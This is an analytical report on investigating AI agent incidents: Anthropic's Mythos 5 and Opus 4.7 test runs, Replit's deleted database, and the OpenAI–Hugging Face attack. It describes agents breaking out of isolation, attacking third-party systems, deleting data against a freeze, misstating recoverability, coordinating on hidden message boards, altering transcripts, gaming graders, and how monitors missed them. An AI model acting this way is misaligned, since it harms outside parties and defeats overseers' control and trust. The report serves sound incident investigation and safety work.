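Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the harness and its own operations. It considered the models' mistake arguably reasonable given the information in the prompt, and thought that clearly stating the permitted targets would probably have kept them off the internet. Under the test, this would place the fault in the environment and the instructions. But Anthropic based its conclusion on the models' stated reasons and had not yet published any reruns to support it.

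A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out rules for organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual security safeguards:

- Verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated.
- Confirm that the task can be solved. When a target is offline, agents look for other routes, and impossible tasks also figure in the OpenAI–Hugging Face case.
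- State in every prompt which targets and actions are permitted.
- Phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").
- Monitor every run as it happens, and stop any that leaves its permitted scope.

The rule about phrasing deals directly with the bad input. A model that is told it has no connection, but finds a working one, may conclude that the connection is simulated. An instruction not to use a connection still applies if one is open.

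### What the reruns added

On 9 September, Anthropic revised its verdict and conceded that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' claims about what they believed. It had also found a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness prevented it from stopping. The model then attacked a third party's system.

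This time Anthropic ran both halves of the test on the three original incidents. In the first half, it gave other Claude models the saved contexts. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the malicious software, it declined to proceed in only about 23% of new samples. Most of the other models declined in 53% to 100%, which suggests the problem was in Mythos 5. In the Opus 4.7 incident, all but one of the other models went ahead in roughly half the samples or more, so the situation itself was misleading. Each sample covered a single turn and followed another model's actions, so these rates may not match how the models would behave in their own runs.

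Anthropic also showed each tool result from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but the rest of its context led it to a different reading. Investigators who run the first half of the test should therefore run it both with the full context and with the evidence alone.

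For the second half, Anthropic changed the input and let the models continue.

| Model | Change to the input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but acted outside the test about as often (around 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the system was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the software by the original route; in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated one |
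| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It acted against the company in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the change |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal model | Permission to end a broken task without penalty | It gave up in every rerun within four turns of finding its target offline |

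The fix therefore differs by model. Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but assumed that it had permission, and an explicit instruction corrected that. The internal model mostly lacked a way out. It did stop in the original run, but that may have been luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. Mythos 5 also had bad input, but it continued despite evidence that should have made it stop and check.

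Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection, but still believes proper isolation would have prevented them. The reruns are limited because another model simulated the tool results and the contexts already contained harmful steps, which may have encouraged more of them. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

### Replit's deleted database

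In a failure from July 2025, the opposite happened: the agent had good input and acted unreasonably. Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) adds that the agent had been told to show him every proposed change first. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that it deleted his live database anyway, during a code freeze.

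On this account, which comes largely from Lemkin, the instruction was correct and explicit. Few engineers who had read it would have deleted the database, so the first half of the test suggests that the model was at fault. An investigator would still need to check whether the instruction was in the context when the agent acted, because the harness might have dropped it from a long conversation.

The instruction's position may also matter. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its permitted targets, the model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. Mythos 5 is a newer model, so this result only suggests what to test.

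The agent's own explanation is of little use. It wrote that it had "panicked", but only afterward, in answer to questions. It also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, although The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a way to reverse database changes.

Replit's case also has an upstream fix, even though the agent's information was sound. The freeze existed only as an instruction in a conversation. If the platform had withdrawn the agent's permission to alter the live database, the freeze would not have depended on the agent following that instruction.

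### Whether correcting the input is enough

Engineers can correct the input quickly and test the correction, which also protects every model that later reads the same source. In the reruns, a one-line note from the operator reduced Opus 4.7's attacks to zero without any retraining.

Critics reply that this removes one occasion for overstepping but leaves the model just as willing to overstep on the next. Their best evidence comes from another test of Mythos 5, run by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press its maintainer into accepting it. In the institute's later experiments, the model continued even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people unconnected to the test.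 When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The institute deliberately gave the model internet access, so the misconfiguration that Anthropic blamed in July cannot explain this case.

The behaviour also occurs outside security tests. Anthropic gave its models simulated programming and data tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none. Both models faced the same scenarios, so faulty input alone cannot explain the difference.

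These tests put models under unusual pressure, so the rates of this behaviour in them do not apply to everyday work. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

The two positions are compatible, because the number of failures depends on both how often the model has an opportunity to overstep and how often it then does so. Some invented figures show what each repair can achieve. Suppose one run in 10,000 presents such an opportunity and the model oversteps in 80% of those runs.

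| Repair | Failures per million runs |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Better checks remove nine in ten occasions | 8 |
| A better model takes 30% of occasions | 30 |
| Both | 3 |

Better checks help more in this example, but they only prevent situations that somebody has foreseen. A better model also helps in situations nobody foresaw. For Mythos 5, the evidence supports improving both the checks and the model. For the lamp order, it supports improving only the checks, and an agent trained to distrust its stock figures might leave the shelves empty.

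## The investigation of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, July and August 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI had to account for about 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages for days, whereas Anthropic had six runs to explain. Two reports were published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's report covered the events from April to July, the company's explanation and its planned changes. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

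The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack software through one specified vulnerability. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had isolated the agents from the internet and from one another. But the agents shared an internal server that supplied software packages. They used it to exchange messages, exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

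### Signals from May to July

OpenAI's investigators later found that agents first wrote a file to the package server on 20 April. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not open. It spent a long time looking for a workaround and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach the internet through the server. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. From the next day on, other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI mentions no alert for any of these events.

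To limit hindsight, the table below leaves out everything that OpenAI discovered only later.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool reported network scanning; responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
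| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the package server | They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and opened a security incident |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity by accounts connected with the server | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

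The decision of 27 June looks like the clearest missed opportunity. By then the responders knew which evaluation the scanning came from and that its agents were using the server to communicate. OpenAI does not give the on-call staff's reasons. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert from one is less alarming than the same alert from elsewhere. This explains the message board less well, since the test did not require agents to talk to each other.

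The responders' findings also failed to reach the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. According to OpenAI, these leaders were not aware on 5 and 6 July of the board or of what the communication between agents meant, although responders had identified the board more than a week earlier and another team had seen an agent using it in May. OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents and can require expertise from several teams.

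OpenAI's response on 5 July fixed the server but did not address why the agents had attacked it. OpenAI removed a credential that many runs had shared, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. It also moved to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the messages. These were sensible security measures, but the next agents received the same kinds of task. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the earliest runs in Wijk and colleagues' data began at about 21:00 that evening. According to OpenAI, the first successful connection to the internet came at six minutes past midnight. Agents had set up a new message board by the end of the next day.

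Stopping the run on 27 June probably would not have prevented the attack by itself, since the pause in early July and the loss of every message delayed the agents by only a few days. Stopping the run and finding out why its agents were communicating might have prevented it, because the investigators would then have had a reason to look at the tasks.

OpenAI also lacked a monitor that could have shown responders what the agents were trying to do. Its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on employees' use of coding agents, and less on research runs like these. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI expanded the system after it knew what to look for, and it gives no false alarm rate. That rate matters because people would soon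 start ignoring a monitor that alerted them to every odd plan in a hacking test.

Under its new response procedure, OpenAI expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under that rule, the staff on duty on 27 June would have had to justify letting the run continue.

### Matching the evidence

When the alert arrived on 19 July, nothing linked it to Hugging Face. The agents had already moved on to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and they expanded their access there while responders investigated. Responders traced part of the activity to an account at an outside storage service, where agents had been leaving files, and preserved the account's contents.

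On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted the company so it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. This suggested that the incidents were connected, though two unrelated intruders could have found the same leak. Hugging Face then reported that its records also contained the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account, which is very hard to explain as coincidence. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement the next day.

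Neither company alone could have connected the breach to the runs that caused it. Hugging Face had signs of an intruder but could not see the runs, and OpenAI had the runs but did not know where their effects had appeared. OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Both companies had kept the small records that confirmed the connection: a server name, an account and some credentials.

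### Reconstructing the message board

METR and Redwood's investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing for their analysis. On the first visit, they had about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the board. By the last visit, they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original chains of thought, and a nearly complete copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries.

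Most of those entries were pieces of files that agents had split up to send to one another, posting each piece separately. Wijk and colleagues reassembled the pieces and found that 1,048,169 entries made up 5,855 files, or about 180 entries per file. Another 63,000 or so entries were individual messages. With an allowance for those their programs had missed, the total was over 70,000 files and messages. Counting raw entries would have overstated the agents' communication about seventeenfold.

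The messages were still hard to understand, because agents wrote in shorthand and assumed readers knew the background. The investigators therefore looked for the tool call that wrote each important message and the runs that read it. The agents' reasoning at those points usually showed what the author meant and whether readers acted on the message.

Tracing could also show whether an idea had spread or had arisen more than once, as with the agents' personal mailboxes. The board alone would show only that these became common. On 9 July, an agent created a directory as its personal mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent did the same after deciding the main board had become too crowded. In its reasoning, it treated the mailbox as a new convention, and the investigators believe it had not seen the earlier one. Several hours after that, a different agent inspected an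 existing mailbox and explicitly copied the design.

The number of messages about Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July. Transcripts showed that a large share of the runs had ended at the same moment, around 01:30, including those of all eleven agents that the analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think that something outside the runs stopped them, though they could not find out what. The drop in messages is therefore weak evidence that the agents had lost interest or found nothing useful, or that they would have stopped on their own.

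### Estimating when each action happened

To decide which agent influenced another, the investigators had to know who acted first. The transcripts gave only an approximate start and end for each run, and OpenAI said it could not recover the exact time of every action in the time available. But agents sometimes saw the real time in a tool's reply, for example when they asked the computer for the date. The investigators used these moments as fixed points and spread the steps between them evenly. If an agent saw the time t₁ at step k₁ and t₂ at step k₂, the estimate for a step k in between is

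```
t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (k − k₁) / (k₂ − k₁)
```

If an agent saw a clock time of 14:00 at step 200 and 14:30 at step 260, linear interpolation would put step 220 at about 14:10. The real time could be different, because one step may take a second and the next ten minutes.

To measure the error, Wijk and colleagues hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Over about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. These results make the estimates look more accurate than they are, because known times tend to cluster and the test covered only times with others nearby. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions. The ten times that the investigators had read from tool replies were right to within seconds, and the ten they had estimated were right to within a few minutes.

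This is accurate enough to describe how the attack developed from hour to hour. It isn't always accurate enough to show which of two agents made a discovery first, particularly near the start or end of a run, where there may be no known time to work from.

### Checking that the transcripts were complete

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for known signs of the intrusion, which mostly finds the agents whose actions investigators already understand. On the second visit, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find their authors. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those to a transcript it had. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set of transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

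OpenAI then broadened its search to every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July whose transcript mentioned the board's location. In another random sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action that wrote 93, attributed six more to agents in the selected runs without finding the action, and could not identify the author of one. In some of the six cases, the transcript ended too early or had lost a section when the agent's computing environment restarted.

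The investigators concluded from this that agents in the set had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. For 99 successes in 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.6% to 99.8%, and for 93 it runs from about 86% to 97%. Both conclusions fit the sample but are slightly stronger than the sample alone would justify. The investigators also estimated from the restarts that 3% to 4% of activity had gone missing in this way, which is consistent with the sample.

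The check started from messages on one board, so it cannot detect agents that only read the board or that communicated elsewhere, and its percentages do not account for them. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the forbidden communication on the package server, and searches of the transcripts suggested that little took place outside it. The agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though the changes were small as far as the investigators could tell.

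Even so, the method is worth copying. Drawing a random sample from one record and looking for each item in another showed OpenAI that the first collection of transcripts was missing most of the attack. Without this check, three researchers with 285 transcripts could have written a detailed and confident account that covered only a minority of the attack.

### AI analysts and their mistakes

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so three people could read only a tiny share of them. Wijk and colleagues had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these often directed further agents of their own. For each of twelve questions, such as whether an agent had helped others to its own disadvantage, the model went through every transcript in sections. It listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other analysts read the highest-rated passages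 and a random sample of the rest, then wrote a summary. The investigators checked selected passages themselves.

The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators caught several kinds of error in them:

- One analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
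- A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine.
- An early search for deception missed the altered transcripts.

Analysts also tended to take the side of the agents they were reading about. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as a temporary diagnostic. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since other agents had approved the change.

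This bias would be a concern with any model, but GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but acknowledge that they might not have noticed. The main culprit had over a thousand runs, too many for a person to read instead. An inquiry with more time could give the same passages to models from other developers, or mix in transcripts with known misconduct and count how many the analysts miss.

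Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but they also say that such an inquiry would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. Some of their findings therefore deserve more trust than others. The number of agents on the board comes from a simple text search that anyone with the data could repeat. The figure of roughly 700 attackers depends on a model's judgement and includes agents that only did preparatory work, such as looking for exposed credentials.

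The agents' motives are even less certain, and the two reports differ on them. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The independent investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce answers that would pass, but held back because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had not earned. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked.

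An analyst classified 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs, so most agents seem to have wanted both. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other runs for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the labels depend on the agents' stated reasons, which may be incomplete.

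The difference affects what engineers should change. Keeping solutions out of reach would remove the incentive if the agents' goal was to get solutions, but not if it was to deceive the scorer. The investigators also learned that OpenAI had never run the check the agents were guarding against. Telling the agents this might have prevented the attack. But they could then have submitted their unearned answers and passed, and OpenAI would have overestimated their ability.

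### Why some agents took part

OpenAI and the independent investigators looked for conditions that made agents more likely to use the board or join the attack. Only one finding in the table comes from changing a condition and rerunning agents.

| Condition | Finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A task that no model had solved | Such tasks made up 198 of the 898 in the benchmark (22%), but 93% of those discussed on the board | Correlation |
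| Reasoning effort | Agents with a larger allowance of reasoning tokens used the board more often | Correlation, although OpenAI set the allowance |
| Contact with other agents | Of 533 agents active on the board shortly before the attack, over 90% joined it | Correlation |
| Production harness and system prompt | Attacks on infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 | Intervention, preliminary |
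| Automatic review of actions | A reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested | Replay of recorded actions |

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. There is a clear mechanism for this, since ExploitGym's instructions allowed only one vulnerability, and for some programs that vulnerability cannot lead to the answer. An agent with such a task had no permitted way to succeed. The agent that started the main board in July first concluded that its task was impossible and then asked others for ideas.

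However, these figures measure what agents discussed, not what made them attack Hugging Face. An agent that solves its task has no reason to ask for help, and its run ends, so agents with unsolved tasks have more time to find the board even if frustration at a hopeless task plays no part.

An unsolved task also isn't necessarily impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators consider 30% to 40% of the programs impossible to exploit in the intended way, or about 270 to 360 tasks, while OpenAI counts only 198 tasks that no model has ever answered correctly. Models may have solved some of the tasks the creators consider impossible by an unintended route, or the creators' estimate may be too high.

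To establish the cause, an investigator could give similar agents solvable versions of the same tasks, or keep the tasks unchanged and let agents report that they are stuck. Anthropic did something close to the second, and its internal model gave up in every rerun once it had permission to end a broken task. This result supports OpenAI's explanation, but Anthropic tested a different model, which had no message board.

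The evidence on effort is somewhat stronger, because OpenAI decided how much reasoning each agent could use. If it had assigned the allowances at random, the comparison would amount to an experiment, but OpenAI does not say how it assigned them. It also launched the agents in several batches. Agents launched on 10 or 11 July could find a busy board straight away, while the first agents had to create it. If the later batches had larger allowances, part of the apparent effect of effort would be due to the launch date.

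More reasoning might also increase participation without making an agent more inclined to misbehave. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding the board in each hour of work. The chance that it has found the board is about 10% after 10 hours and about 39% after 50. Comparing participation per hour of work would separate this effect from a growing willingness to break rules. The distinction matters less to an engineer who only has to decide how long agents may run, since a shorter limit would help in both cases.

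The influence of other agents is the hardest to isolate. Participation rose quickly after one agent showed that the attack could work, and some agents referred to the others to justify joining. One of them reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". But the demonstration also made joining more useful, so an agent might have joined for that reason alone. An investigator could test this by restoring agents to the moment before they found the board and running them with and without its messages. Nobody has reported such a test. OpenAI restricted access to the research model after the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not run it.

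### The reruns with a production harness

After the incident, OpenAI reran agents to study the harness, using a new evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. It compared the simple prompts used for research models with the harness and system prompt that customers get. In preliminary experiments, the customer setup could reduce the rate to less than 1% of its level with the simple prompts.

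Because OpenAI changed the setup itself, this is better evidence of cause than the correlations above. The large effect is also believable, since a short note from the operator stopped Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's reruns. But OpenAI leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the result, including the original rate and the number of runs. If the original rate was 10%, an engineer would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to be confident that the new rate was no higher than 0.1%. The phrase "could fall" may also describe only the best of several results.

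OpenAI describes the production harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and as that of its coding agent, Codex, in another. It does not name the model it tested, so the result may not apply to the model that carried out most of the attack. It also changed the harness and the system prompt at the same time. Testing each change separately would show whether agents need different software or only clearer instructions. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the original prompt, which prevents others from running those tests.

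OpenAI also can't simply adopt the production setup for its capability tests, because those tests are meant to find out what a model can do with few restrictions, and a prompt that makes agents more cautious may lower their scores. A more useful experiment would be to add one sentence about permitted targets to the research prompt, then measure both the misconduct and the benchmark score.

OpenAI applied the automatic reviewer to actions that agents had already taken, so the agents never had to respond to a refusal. In a live run, they might have stopped, asked for permission or looked for another way. The replay is therefore good evidence that the reviewer recognises such actions, but weaker evidence that the attack would have failed.

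### Was it a rare confluence?

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier, caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led other agents away from their goal. If this combination was rare, OpenAI's own chronology should show hardly any instances of it in the preceding months.

| Event | Obstacle in the task | Messages between agents | Result |
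|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May, training | Online documents the agent could not open | None reported | Failed attempt to reach the internet |
| 12–13 May, training | A missing file | Yes | The first message board; one agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for the file |
| 26 May, research runs | A file the agents could not obtain | Yes, in some of the runs | Internet access; agents wrote to Hugging Face with exposed credentials |
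| 26 June–4 July, ExploitGym | Unsolved tasks in the benchmark | Yes | Administrator control of the package server, then an outage |
| 8–13 July, ExploitGym | The same | Yes | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 19 July, ExploitGym, another internal model | The same | It used material that earlier agents had left behind | Wide access to OpenAI's infrastructure |

Blocked tasks and communication between agents thus occurred together several times in about ten weeks, in different kinds of work. OpenAI does not give the length of every run, so persistence is harder to compare, but the company had trained the research model to be persistent. The board also reappeared after OpenAI erased it. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that these models had tended to create improvised boards since at least May. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the May activity on Hugging Face was connected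 with the July attack. If the events were independent, the behaviour looks more common, since agents arrived at it separately.

The conditions also made one another more likely. An agent with an impossible task uses more of its allowance, and an agent that works longer is more likely to find the board. If three unrelated conditions each occurred in one run out of 100, all three would occur together in one run out of a million. But suppose that 22% of agents get an unsolved task, half of these work for a long time, and a fifth of those find the board. All three conditions would then occur in 2.2% of runs, or 440 out of 20,000, though every share here except the 22% is invented. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July and about 1,200 used the board, which is a minority but far too many for a tail failure.

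OpenAI's description fits the outcome better than the conditions that led to it. Only one of these episodes ended with hundreds of agents inside another company's systems, and that outcome also required exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws at both companies. In Richard Cook's terms, many small faults had to combine, and the same combination may never occur again. But the blocked tasks, the agents' persistence and their improvised communication had already recurred, and they could lead to a different accident.

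OpenAI's planned changes are more cautious than its description of the incident, because they are designed for agents that will try again. The company is tightening isolation, watching more runs, giving responders clearer authority to stop an evaluation, and training models to respect limits. It connects this training with behaviour it found in earlier training runs. The plan does not include a check that a task can be solved, which Anthropic now requires of its testers. Such a check would be difficult for ExploitGym, since a better model may be able to solve some of the 198 unsolved tasks. Letting an agent report that it is stuck and end its run without penalty would avoid that difficulty, and OpenAI could test the effect with the evaluation it has already built.

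## Tracing behaviour back to training, and who can check

Reruns can show that one model oversteps in a situation where others don't, but not how that difference arose. In Anthropic's reruns, for example, Mythos 5 was far less likely than most other Claude models to stop before publishing malicious software. All the models were given the same context, so the difference came from the models themselves, and probably from how Anthropic had trained them.

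Few inquiries need to trace behaviour back to training. The one into the lamp order doesn't, because almost any agent would have placed that order. Investigators have reason to suspect training when the behaviour persists after the input is corrected, or when it also appears in unrelated tasks. They then want to know the model's propensity, its tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. A single bad action is weak evidence of a propensity. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a model may do harm for benign reasons, and that researchers who looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

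### How a broken task can teach an agent to overstep

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In one common version, the model makes several attempts at each task, and the program compares each score R with the average for the group:

```
A = R − average(R)
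```

Training makes attempts with a positive A (the attempt's score minus the average score) more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose a task depends on a file that somebody forgot to supply. In seven of eight attempts, the model reports the missing file and scores 0. In the other, it breaks into a neighbouring server, finds the file and scores 1. The average score is 1/8, so A is +7/8 for the break-in and −1/8 for each honest report. Training on this one task therefore makes the model more likely to break in and less likely to report a problem.

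If the file had been there, all eight attempts might have scored 1, even if one included a needless break-in. Every A would then be zero, and the model would have learned nothing about breaking in from this task. Broken tasks are therefore especially dangerous in training, because overstepping may be the only way to score.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

A fault in the reward can also affect a whole model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later and published a detailed account in early May. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened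 the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

Withdrawing the update linked the flattery to the update as a whole. To find which change was responsible, OpenAI would have had to train versions that each left out one change. Because it suspected a combination of changes, it would also have had to train versions that left out several.

The account is more informative about the decision to release the model. Standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results, a decision it later called wrong.

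### Four kinds of evidence

Investigators have four main ways to look for a cause in training. The table lists them from weakest to strongest evidence of cause. A checkpoint here is a saved version of the model, not a saved state of a run.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Search past training runs for the behaviour | The behaviour occurred, and the grader may have rewarded it | Whether the reward changed the model |
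| Plot the behaviour's rate over training | It became more or less common | Whether the model changed or only its tasks did |
| Give several checkpoints the same test | The model changed between two points | Which of the many tasks in between changed it |
| Retrain from a checkpoint without the suspected reward or data | Removing that ingredient changes the behaviour | Whether other ingredients have the same effect |

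A search has to cover a very large number of records. After finding a fourth incident in August, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from training, for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million (about 2%). Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents but nothing else of similar severity.

When a behaviour is rare, even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a behaviour occurs in one training episode in 10,000, and a classifier catches 90% of the cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other episodes. In a million episodes, it finds 90 of the 100 real cases and adds about 1,000 false ones, so about one flag in twelve is correct. Someone has to check a sample of the flags before anyone can report how often the behaviour occurs.

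The classifier's results also depend on what it reads. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning text led it to classify the setting as simulated. Without the reasoning text, it flagged about 50%. A search that relies on the chain of thought can therefore miss cases in which a model has rationalised its behaviour. Investigators could run the search with and without the reasoning text and examine the episodes where the results differ.

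The measured rate of a behaviour can also rise during training without the model becoming more prone to it. If developers add harder tasks halfway through, agents may start probing their surroundings more often. If the model begins to write more openly about its plans, the classifier will catch more cases even though the behaviour has not become more common. Giving every checkpoint the same test rules out the first explanation, but it rules out the second only if the test scores actions instead of reasoning.

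### What OpenAI found in its training runs

For its August report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched millions of past training and evaluation runs, including runs from the training of the models involved. It found tasks in which an unintended solution had earned a reward. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent obtained the hidden original and copied it into its answer. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, which the interface had no way to set. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time.

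The second task works like the invented one with the missing file. OpenAI says that it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to guarantee that every task can be solved as intended. It found the probing especially common when tools or internet access the agent expected were missing or broken.

OpenAI also reports how three kinds of behaviour changed during training. It published charts for probing and communication, but only a statement for cheating.

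| Behaviour | Change over training |
|---|---|
| Cheating, mostly by finding answers on public websites or in version histories | Rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident |
| Probing infrastructure outside the task | Rose during one training run of the main research model |
| Unauthorised communication between agents | Stayed roughly level overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply |

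The result for communication shows why a single rate is not enough. Suppose agents exchange forbidden messages in 100 of every 10,000 runs throughout training, but the number of those runs with serious messages grows from 2 to 30. A monitor that tracks only the overall rate would show no change.

OpenAI believes the communication came from legitimate training. It teaches its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and some of them carried the habit over to tasks where the tool was switched off. An agent would leave a note in a shared system, perhaps only as a reminder to itself, and another agent would find it and infer that it was not working alone. OpenAI says training then reinforced this behaviour.

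The main research model had also trained while the first message board and an unplanned route to the internet existed. This bears on whether the July attack came from a rare combination of events. Agents set up a new board after OpenAI replaced the server, which suggested that agents readily invent such boards. But if the model learned the idea from the first board, the two boards are not independent cases, and the behaviour may be less common among models in general but more firmly established in this one.

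These findings are good evidence that graders rewarded overstepping and that overstepping became more common. They are weaker evidence that the rewards caused the increase, because a model that becomes more capable during training may also start to succeed at break-ins it previously failed at. OpenAI had also used hindsight to improve its search for the behaviours seen in the attack, so the search is better at finding those behaviours than others that might have contributed.

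The label "cheating" also adds some uncertainty. OpenAI notes that developers sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut, so the classifier has to make a distinction that people find difficult.

### What a retraining experiment would add

OpenAI could test its explanation by training two branches from a checkpoint saved before the probing increased, one on the original tasks and one on the same tasks without those in which probing had earned a reward. It could then run both on the infrastructure-attack evaluation it built after the incident. Another pair of branches, trained with and without the collaboration tool, would test the explanation for the message boards.

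Training is partly random, so two branches can differ even if they receive identical tasks. The relevant sample size is the number of trained branches, however many times the engineers test each one. If one branch of each kind exists and the task set makes no difference, the branch without the suspected tasks still has a one-in-two chance of probing less. With three of each, the chance that all three cleaned-up branches probe less than all three originals is

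```
1 / C(6,3) = 1 / 20
```

where C(6,3) is the number of ways to choose three branches out of six. With four of each, it is 1 in 70. Six or eight training runs of a leading model would be very expensive, which is one reason to start from a late checkpoint or use a smaller model. The result may then not hold for the full run.

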